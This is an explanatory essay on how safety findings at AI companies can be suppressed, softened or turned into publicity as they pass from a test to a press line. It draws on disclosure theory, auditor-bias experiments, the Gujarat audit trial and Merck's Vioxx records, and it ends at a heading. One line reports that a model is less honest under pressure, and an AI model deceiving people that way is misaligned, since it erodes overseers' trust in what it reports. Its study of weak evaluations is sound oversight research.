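# Keeping safety reporting independent of commercial messaging inside AI companies

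## How a safety finding becomes a public statement

Companies that build advanced AI models and earn their money by selling them also test those models for danger, decide whether to release them, and write the public account of the results. Their safety reporting is independent to the extent that the people who produce and describe a finding can work without interference from commercial messaging, meaning whatever a company says to sell products, raise money or protect its reputation. Outsiders can seldom check whether reporting is independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, note that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

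### Documents and roles

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. The current version as of December 2026 was 3.4, in force since July (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

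The public mostly learns about safety findings from a system card (some companies call it a model card), the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. About 40 of those pages report how well the model does at coding, science and office work, so the safety document also contains material that a sales team can use.

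Companies also write risk reports separate from the system card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, provides for a separate model report on the most serious risks, with details repeated in system cards at launch. Anthropic publishes a broader risk assessment every three to six months. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* was published with confidential details redacted.

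The release decision is whether to make a model available, and it includes the authority to delay or refuse. Companies sometimes hold models back. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

People who write about this problem usually compare AI companies with drug companies, which also test what they sell, know more about the results than anyone outside, and profit when the results look good. Lawsuits have made many drug companies' internal documents public. The industry also has long experience with firewalls, which are rules that separate the medical staff who produce findings from the sales staff who profit from how those findings are presented. The comparison is limited because a US drug company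 needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine, whereas under the published frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own leaders make the final decision on a release.

### From test to press line

Suppose evaluators ask a new model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure 100 times, and it gives usable help 12 times. Before testing, the company had decided that extra safeguards would be necessary if the model helped in 10 or more of 100 trials. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the companies' own descriptions of their practice.

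Evaluators choose the test, often with outside specialists, while managers set the budget and the date. A company in a hurry can use short written questions instead of a long task with tools, which will probably make the model look less dangerous. The company can also leave a subject out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion that year because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. That may be sensible, but a reader who sees only the results will not notice what was left out.

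Next, the evaluators run the test, and the result depends on how hard they try to draw out the model's capabilities. OpenAI aims to use the model's strongest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Cutting the testing period from three weeks to one therefore tends to lower the score, even when evaluators report it honestly.

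Random variation also leaves room to influence the result. A score of 12 in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 20 percent, so a manager can reasonably ask for a second run. But asking only when the result is bad skews the findings. A model with a true rate of 12 percent will score below a limit of 10 in about 23 percent of runs. If the team repeats every run that reaches the limit and counts the second result, the chance of ending up below it rises to about 40 percent without anyone changing a figure.

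Engineers then add safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters to block them, monitor use, and limit who gets access. Product staff have a legitimate interest in how strict the filters are, because blocking harmless questions drives customers away. Anthropic reports that the filters on Fable 5.1 still stop some harmless uses, though fewer than its predecessor's did at launch. Commercial pressure can affect how strict the filters are without changing the safety test. Safeguards can also differ between products. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but vetted customers get Mythos with some of the restrictions relaxed, so a reassuring result for one may not hold for the other.

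In the retest, the evaluators repeat the 100 requests and the model helps once. One success in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5 percent, so the improvement may be much smaller than the apparent twelvefold drop. A more serious problem is that the retest reuses the old requests, while a determined person would reword them until something got through. OpenAI now describes rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model as a "flawed approach" and says it examines each safeguard more thoroughly instead. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, draws a similar lesson from work at Google DeepMind, that attacks testers have not adapted to a defence can create false confidence in it. A manager who funds only the repeat test gets an accurate, reassuring figure that doesn't measure how well the safeguards resist adapted attacks.

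Next, the evaluators write the internal report. At OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that weighs all the evidence rather than applying the limit automatically. Someone has to interpret the scores. In one test of political manipulation, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those are reasonable objections, and Anthropic published them with the finding. Still, a team with a launch date may look harder for flaws in a score when it is unwelcome.

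Next, the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's committee makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can do so without the committee. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. These rules date from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the periodic Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide any release plans that depend on it. At either company, a rival's upcoming launch could make a remaining risk easier to accept, and the statement "We judged the risk acceptable" would be accurate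 whether or not the launch had influenced the decision.

Evaluators usually supply the text for the system card, and lawyers, security staff and communications staff may edit it. Some cuts are necessary because a full description of the 12 successes might help an attacker. But Anthropic also allows redactions in its Risk Reports for trade secrets and other confidential business information, and outsiders cannot easily check whether those redactions are justified. It commits to disclosing each redaction and trying to give a brief reason for it.

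Wording can distort a finding as much as deletion can. Samadi argues that a reader needs to see what the testers compared the model with, where the limit lay, whether safeguards were on, and what uncertainty remains. A statement can omit any of these and still be true. A label leaves out even more. OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model "Medium" for persuasion, although the voice version scored low and the text version only just crossed the threshold. The choice of unit also matters. In an invented example, "helped in 12 percent of attempts" and "would help 72 percent of users who try ten times" describe the same result if each attempt is independent, but few companies would choose the second wording.

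Marketing and product staff typically write the launch post. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with performance, speed and price, and "Safety and alignment" comes sixth among its eight headings. That is an ordinary order for a product announcement. It also means that many customers will learn about the model from a text in which safety is a minor subject. Finally, a spokesperson gives journalists a sentence or two. By then the finding might have passed through these forms:

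| Text | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Test record | The model gave usable help in 12 of 100 trials. |
| Internal report | Usable help fell from 12 trials to 1 with safeguards on. Nobody has yet tried to get around them. |
| System card | With safeguards on, the model gave usable help in 1 percent of trials. |
| Launch post | The model comes with our strongest safeguards so far. |
| Press line | We test our models extensively before release. |

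Every line could be true. Someone who reads only the last two would not know that the company had found anything.

### Suppression, softening and publicity

Suppression keeps a finding from people who could act on it. The company may cancel the test, leave the result out of the system card, or publish the card only after customers have the model. Selective disclosure, which means publishing only favourable results, is also a form of suppression.

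Softening a finding means publishing it but making it seem smaller than the evidence warrants. The system card line in the table does this by giving the 1 percent without the 12 percent and omitting that nobody had attacked the safeguards.

The third distortion is using a finding as publicity. A company can present a dangerous ability as proof that its product is powerful or that it acts responsibly. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model, and gave transparency as its reason for speaking. The warning was useful to people who defend computer networks, but it also signalled to future customers that Astra was very good at technical work. Readers cannot tell from the text alone which purpose mattered more, and both may have been sincere. A better test is whether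 the company is equally open about findings with no sales value, such as the statement in Anthropic's card that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models.

Publicity tends to make a danger look larger, so an inspector who checks only for suppression and softening, which make it look smaller, will miss the exaggeration.

### Five kinds of independence

"Independent" can refer to at least five arrangements, and a company can grant them one at a time.

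- Reporting line: who supervises the evaluators and can promote or dismiss them. A spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) disputed that the team was gone and said the research leaders for the main risk areas all report to the head of safety.
- Pay: whether the evaluators' income depends on sales, the share price or a renewed contract. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. Its own employees, who write the reports, are not under that rule.
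- Control of time and scope: who chooses the tests, the version of the model and the deadline.
- Control of wording, or editorial control: who can change, delay or block what the evaluators publish.
- Power over release: whether the evaluators can stop or postpone a launch, or only advise.

An evaluation team that reports straight to the board can still lack every other kind of independence. Its members may own company shares, the product manager may give them only five days for their work, the communications department may edit their chapter of the system card, and the chief executive may launch over their objection. An outside laboratory with charitable funding and full control over its text could be constrained in a different way, if the company lets it test only an early version of the model.

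Evaluators should not necessarily have all five. A team with power over release can act on what it finds, but colleagues have more reason to pressure it for favorable results because its findings can block revenue. A team that only advises may face less pressure over its findings but a greater risk that the leadership ignores them. Companies negotiate these terms separately. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers outside assessors who work inside the company, has separate headings for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

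### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of this chain is out of public view, and each source of evidence covers only part of it. Experiments can show that an incentive changes what people report, because researchers can assign the incentive at random, but the participants rarely have a company's future at stake. Court records contain the emails and drafts that passed between scientists, managers and sales staff, but only at companies that were sued, so they are little help in estimating how often such things happen. Studies before and after a reform can measure whether reporting changed, though other things may have changed at the same time.

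Staff can describe pressure that was never written down, but those who speak publicly are a small and unusual group. Readers can compare a company's published safety reports with its promises and check its written rules to see who is supposed to decide, but these documents don't show how a decision was actually made. Outside evaluators can learn more, since some see material that the public does not. However, they usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of that work.

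## Theory and experiments on reporting under a conflict of interest

A company would gain nothing from selective disclosure if readers always assumed the worst about results they had not seen. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that readers should assume the worst under some conditions. Both analysed sellers who know how good a product is and can withhold this information but cannot lie.

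### What readers can infer from silence

Suppose many companies have run the same safety test, scored from 0 to 100 with every score equally common, and readers know that each company has a score. If no company published, readers would expect 50 from each, so every company above 50 would do better by publishing. The silent companies would then average 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the lowest scorers were silent and readers took silence to mean a low score. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

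Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on strong assumptions. Readers must know that the company has a finding, the company must be able to prove it without any drawback, and both sides must interpret it the same way. Publishing a safety finding can have a drawback, because the details might help an attacker. A company with a bad result can then keep quiet alongside companies that have good reasons to do so.

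Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts. In Dye's model, the manager may have no information to publish, so outsiders cannot tell a company that is hiding something from one that has nothing to report.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a new AI model is safe with probability 1/2, and the company holds a finding about it with probability p. The finding is always correct, and the company publishes only good news. If the model is safe, the company is silent only when it has no finding, which happens with probability (1 − p)/2 overall. If the model is unsafe, the company is silent whether or not it has tested, which adds 1/2. The chance that the model is safe, given silence, is therefore

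(1 − p)/2 ÷ [(1 − p)/2 + 1/2] = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

When p is 0.8, belief in safety after silence falls from 50 percent to 17 percent. When p is 0.2, it falls only to 44 percent. When p is 1, it falls to zero, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. The share of silent companies that are concealing a bad result is p/(2 − p), which is 67 percent when p is 0.8 and 11 percent when p is 0.2.

So a company with bad news benefits when outsiders think it probably never ran the test. Public commitments to test, such as entries in medical trial registers, push p towards 1. Safety frameworks partly have the same effect. Readers would notice a missing result on any subject that OpenAI's framework lists, but they can infer much less from silence about persuasion, which the framework no longer covers.

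The readers in this example also know the company's publishing policy and calculate correctly. A reader who never thinks about the missing test keeps their estimate at 50 percent, and if enough readers do this, concealment benefits the company even when p is high.

### Choosing which test to report

A company that has to publish a test result can still pick its best one. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests. It fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the company has about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

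How much a company misleads readers by publishing only its best test result depends on what they know. Suppose half of all models are safe, safe models pass every test, and unsafe models pass a given test 30 percent of the time. A reader who sees one pass and believes the company ran one test should think the model 77 percent likely to be safe. If the reader knew that the pass was the best of five results, the figure would be 55 percent. Publishing all five results would solve most of the problem, because an unsafe model passes all five only about once in 400 times. These figures assume independent tests, but real tests of one model are seldom independent, which weakens the effect of selective reporting. If the five tests always agreed, an unsafe model's chance of producing a pass to publish would stay at 30 percent.

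Companies can get a similar advantage without hiding anything, by making the test easy. Suppose readers believe that 30 percent of models are safe, and will accept any model that is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. The company designs a test that every safe model passes, along with three in seven unsafe ones. Sixty percent of models then pass, and half of those are safe. Readers who reason correctly accept every model that passes, even though they know that only 30 percent of models are safe and know exactly how the test works. Publishing the method and every result does not prevent this unless someone other than the company has a say in how hard the test is.

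### Bias without intent

In these calculations the company is a single actor that knows the truth and decides what to reveal. But the people who write findings may not think they are hiding anything. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues wrote *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) after the collapse of Enron, a US energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that overstated its profits. They use the term "moral seduction" for pressure on professionals to slant their conclusions, which builds up gradually and which most of them do not notice. They think deliberate corruption is probably the exception.

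Moore and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. People look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. They go along with slanted proposals they would not have made themselves. They also defend earlier leniency with more leniency. For example, an auditor might let a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would call the first decision into question. In the third year the auditor approves a clear breach, hoping the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are covering up together. Moore and colleagues present this sequence as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

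Timing makes the pressure worse. An auditor who objects will certainly disappoint people they work with every day and may lose income, while the lawsuit they risk by going along may never come. An evaluator deciding whether to ask for a launch delay is in much the same position, since asking will anger colleagues this week and staying quiet might lead to an accident next year.

If the theory is right, investigators who look for an incriminating memo will often find none, because nobody intended anything that needed hiding. In hearings in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, looked for such proof against auditors, and the industry's lobbyists replied that nobody could point to a single tainted audit. Likewise, a lack of incriminating emails inside an AI company would be weak evidence that its findings were undistorted. This also makes the theory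 hard to test from documents, since it seems consistent with both finding a damning memo and finding none.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first studied 139 working auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to accept the company's figures. Half read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company accepted its figures 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. A gap that large would arise by chance about four times in 100.

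The eight-point difference is modest, but it came from an imaginary employer in a questionnaire, and the participants had reason to be careful. All of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. More experienced auditors did no better. Half the auditors had to work out their own figures before judging the company's. According to moral seduction theory, this should have made it harder for them to go along with a slanted proposal, but the order made no detectable difference.

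The second experiment paid people for accuracy. The researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a fictional internet company. Everyone read the same documents. After advising their clients, the agents each gave the experimenters a private valuation. They were told to be impartial and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert figure, which eight professors of accounting and finance had set at $14 million. The sellers' agents gave an average valuation of $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

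The agents knew that their role had affected them but badly misjudged how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Some agents earned a flat fee, others a share of their client's gains, and others hoped for further business from the client. These differences in pay did not detectably change the agents' private valuations. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to someone with a known preference affects private beliefs more than money does. But the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. It is safer to conclude that a flat fee did not eliminate the bias. This matters for proposals to strip evaluators of shares or bonuses, which may be sensible but would leave evaluators answering to the same managers.

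In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent earned a flat fee and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The gap between the two sides persisted ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). A few minutes of friendly conversation made no clear difference. Agents who never met their clients had an average bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, though this difference may have been chance. When the researchers offered a bet on accuracy, 57 percent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25 percent were.

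Another explanation for the private valuations is that the agents may have wanted to stay consistent with the advice they had already given their clients. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility and reply that working professionals would feel the same pull more strongly. Under either explanation, a researcher at an AI company who has helped write a confident launch post will probably find it harder to judge the same model's dangers impartially afterwards.

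### Warning readers about the conflict

Readers of a system card know that the company wrote it, and they can make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines whether people make the right allowances, and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details. In the experiment, which had 147 students, some guessed the value of coins in jars and others advised them. The advisers could examine each jar closely, while the guessers saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away.

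Guessers always earned more for accuracy, and so did one group of advisers. The other advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and in half of those cases the guesser saw a notice of this incentive in large type under the advice. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser earns more for accurate guesses | Adviser earns more for high guesses, no notice | Adviser earns more for high guesses, with notice |
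|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

The notice made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4, while guessers increased their discount by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues explain that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect from readers. Advisers may also feel freer to exaggerate once readers have been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

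The evidence that the guessers did worse is more mixed. Their errors grew by about $1.50, which was statistically significant, but the changes in earnings were only borderline significant. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the truth. With the notice, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied more.

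Cain and colleagues repeated the experiment with 261 people and real house prices, which participants could judge better than jars of coins. This time the same pairs worked together for four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 when nobody disclosed it and $255,000 when they disclosed it themselves, so the exaggeration was not limited to coin jars.

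Readers have trouble discounting biased advice even when they know the direction of the bias. In another study that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned whether the person suggesting it wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

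Later findings are more mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms seem to prevent the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in laboratory settings that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI company's safety report is very different, because most of its statements are true and the people who write it probably believe them.

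One remedy did help in the last of four studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), where people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A system card would come close to that arrangement if it printed an outside evaluator's conclusion beside the company's own, but not if it only included a general statement that the company assessed its own model.

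### Changing who hires the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they have traditionally chosen and paid the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of an alternative, which the researchers ran with the state's regulator. The trial covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions, and a random half kept the old system.

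For the other half, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but independent checks found 59 percent of plants above it. Auditors reported 73 percent of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of readings in the independent checks. Some auditors had probably measured nothing. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of the full set of measurements.

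The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for the plants that the researchers had assigned to them, so better auditors joining the trial cannot explain the result. Pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties from the regulator. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the independent checks.

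We can't tell from the trial how much each part of the package contributed to the result. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. With a fixed fee but no random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. They also point out that two years may be too short to see whether the checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

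Two differences may explain why the Gujarat trial improved reporting when a bonus for accuracy failed to remove the bias in the valuation experiments. First, many of the Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing numbers and knew it, so checks and bonuses gave them a reason to stop. These measures help much less when someone sincerely believes a slanted judgement. Second, the trial ended the auditors' dependence on the client, while the agents in the laboratory remained dependent on theirs.

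### From auditors and students to AI evaluators

None of these experiments involved staff at AI companies. The participants were students and volunteers who took on a role for a few dollars and a single session. Evaluators at an AI company could be more biased, because they work there for years, may own its shares, and will keep seeing the people whose launch they delayed. They could also be less biased, because they have professional reputations and colleagues who can challenge them, while none of the laboratory participants faced any punishment for a slanted report.

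The role itself could also help evaluators report hazards. In the valuation experiments, people leaned towards whichever side they had to serve, and a company can tell its evaluators that their job is to look for danger. They might then exaggerate danger, for much the same reason that the sellers' agents exaggerated the price. A company that wanted to avoid missing a real hazard might reasonably prefer that bias. The benefit would shrink if the same people also had to help sell the model.

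Bias from a conflict of interest depends more on whether the evidence can support more than one conclusion than on job titles. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose accounting cases without clear answers. This bias can affect a decision about whether a high score on political manipulation was real or the test was too easy much more than it can affect an automated count of correct answers.

The same distinction limits what the Gujarat checks could do for AI. A second team can remeasure the particles from a chimney and compare the numbers. An outside evaluator could likewise rerun a company's test on the same version of the model, and would probably catch an invented score. But no instrument can show how hard the evaluators should have tried to draw out a dangerous ability. If the company's test was weak, repeating it would produce the same reassuring result.

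No one can assign a company's own employees at random. Random assignment could work for outside evaluators, and some people have proposed paying them from a shared fund, but they would need time to learn each company's systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest longer assignments where learning the client's books is costly. The polluters in Gujarat also had reason to care what an honest report would contain, because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected utilities at about one plant in ten.

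The closest comparison to evaluators inside an AI company may be a case that Duflo and colleagues mention in a footnote, in which two teams at a credit rating agency judged the same complex bundles of debt. One team focused on winning business and the other on monitoring the ratings afterwards. A 2011 study by the finance researchers Griffin and Tang found that the monitoring team was more accurate, and that the size of the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Staff were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the separation may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, but the study is evidence that salaried employees can produce a better judgement than colleagues closer to the sale.

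A better judgement helps only if someone acts on it. Arthur Andersen's Professional Standards Group was supposed to hold the firm's auditors to high standards of accuracy and independence. It made recommendations about the Enron account, but the firm's top executives overruled them.

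## Vioxx in the trial and court records

The US drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress and people who sued the company obtained many of its internal documents, so outsiders can compare what Merck's scientists knew on a given date with what the company was telling journals, regulators and doctors.

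### VIGOR and the three missing heart attacks

Vioxx (rofecoxib) competed with older anti-inflammatory drugs that can damage the stomach. Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with one of these, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, but more people had heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen. Merck announced the first results in March 2000, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial paper in November.

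The paper gave percentages that corresponded to 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. It left out three more heart attacks among people on Vioxx. The journal's editors learned of these in 2001, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, made updated data public, and they assumed that the authors had found out too late to include them. Then the lawsuits produced a memo dated July 5, 2000. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, concluded from it that at least two authors had known about the three heart attacks at least two weeks before submitting their first revision, and four and a half months before publication. The editors also learned from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it.

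Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date set in advance. The cut-off for heart events was February 10, 2000, but the trial kept counting stomach events for about another month. Such a gap favours the drug even if every count is accurate, because benefits are counted for longer than harms.

The editors recalculated the results with the missing cases included. The table shows the relative risk, which is the rate of heart attacks on Vioxx divided by the rate on naproxen, followed by its 95 percent confidence interval.

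| | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| Patients with no medical reason to take aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The three cases changed the overall result only a little, but they undermined the paper's reassuring claim that the risk differed between patients who had a medical reason to take aspirin and everyone else. All three patients had no such reason, and the editors called the claim misleading once the cases were included.

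The paper's wording probably softened the finding more than the missing cases did. It presented the result as fewer heart attacks with naproxen rather than more with Vioxx. It suggested that naproxen protects the heart as aspirin does, by blocking a substance that helps blood to clot. VIGOR could not test this because nobody in it took a placebo. To account for the whole fivefold difference, naproxen would have to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, which is a large effect. But the numbers were small, and at the low end of the confidence interval 40 percent would be enough. The theory was therefore reasonable to propose in 2000, though nobody had shown it to be true.

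Outside authors are supposed to check a company's account of its own trial. VIGOR investigator Thomas Schnitzer said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that investigators who did not work for Merck learned of the extra heart events only six months after publication. He added that they arguably had no need to know, since the events fell outside the study as defined in advance.

### What the sales force told doctors

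Merck had more than 3,000 representatives visiting doctors about Vioxx. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memo from a Democratic congressman to party colleagues on a House committee, describes the instructions these representatives received, based on more than 20,000 pages that Merck supplied.

In April 2000, a month after the VIGOR announcement, Merck gave the representatives a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card. Its figures implied that patients on Vioxx were 11 times less likely to die than patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs, and 8 times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes. The card left out VIGOR and took its figures from pain-relief trials that Merck had run before the drug was approved. Fewer than 300 patients in those trials had taken the VIGOR dose for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 in VIGOR itself. The card also seems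 to have overstated its evidence. It described 3,595 person-years of treatment with Vioxx, but the research abstract it cited reported 3,595 patients treated for an average of five and a half months, which is about 1,650 person-years.

In February 2001 a committee of FDA advisers voted that doctors should know about VIGOR's heart results. The next day Merck sent its representatives a bulletin telling them, in capital letters, not to start any discussion of the meeting or the study. If a doctor asked, they were to say that they could not discuss VIGOR because it was not in the label (the official prescribing information), suggest a written question to Merck's medical services department, and refer to the card. Waxman notes that the law did allow them to discuss safety concerns that were not in the label. Merck called a doctor's worry about the drug an "obstacle". A passage reprinted in KevinMD's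 *Vioxx, the implosion of Merck, and aftershocks at the FDA* (2004) mentions a document, labeled "Dodge Ball Vioxx", on handling questions.

When doctors wrote to medical services, the department's replies presented the card's data before the VIGOR results. One letter, from March 2001, included the card's table of deaths but left out the placebo column. The rate of cardiovascular deaths was 0.1 on Vioxx, 0.8 on the other drugs and zero on placebo, so without that column readers saw only the comparison that favored Vioxx. The medical staff were separate from the sales staff but still sent out the sales figures, and separation can't help much when both departments work from the same slanted material.

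In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter, which said the company had run a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR (quoted in BioCentury, *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion*, 2001). The agency also objected to a May press release headed "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx" and called that claim "simply incomprehensible". That autumn Merck launched a sales campaign, Project Offense, which still told representatives to take worried doctors through the whole card.

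Waxman was a political opponent of the industry's sales practices, but the memo quotes the bulletins by date and title, so its account of the instructions is hard to dispute. The memo is weaker evidence of their effect, because representatives may not have followed every bulletin. Merck also spent $300 million advertising Vioxx directly to the public, so nobody can say how many prescriptions the card produced.

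### The label change and the withdrawal

The FDA's first draft of a new label, in October 2001, contained a warning that heart attacks in VIGOR were five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. Merck wanted the information in the less prominent precautions section. After about six months of negotiation, it largely got its way. The April 2002 label listed the risk as a precaution, left out a graph of how the risk grew over time, and described the significance of the heart findings as "unknown". But the FDA refused to include the early trials that the card relied on.

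A Merck vice president for medical and scientific affairs wrote to doctors about the label change (Yates, 2002). In September 2003, Merck-funded researchers were about to present a study that found more heart attacks on Vioxx than on a competing drug. In a bulletin, Merck told its sales representatives not to raise the study and, if a doctor did, to point to the new label and repeat that the significance of the findings was unknown. A regulator had accepted this statement of scientific doubt, and the sales force then used it against new evidence that might have reduced the doubt.

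The trial that ended sales, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx could stop polyps from coming back in the large bowel. About 2,600 people took either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, and because the comparison was with a placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain the result this time. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a study of British patient records, puts the difference at 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, when more than 2 million people were taking it. Peter Kim, president of Merck Research Laboratories, called the increase "unexpected" and said that it began after 18 months of treatment, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx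 From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

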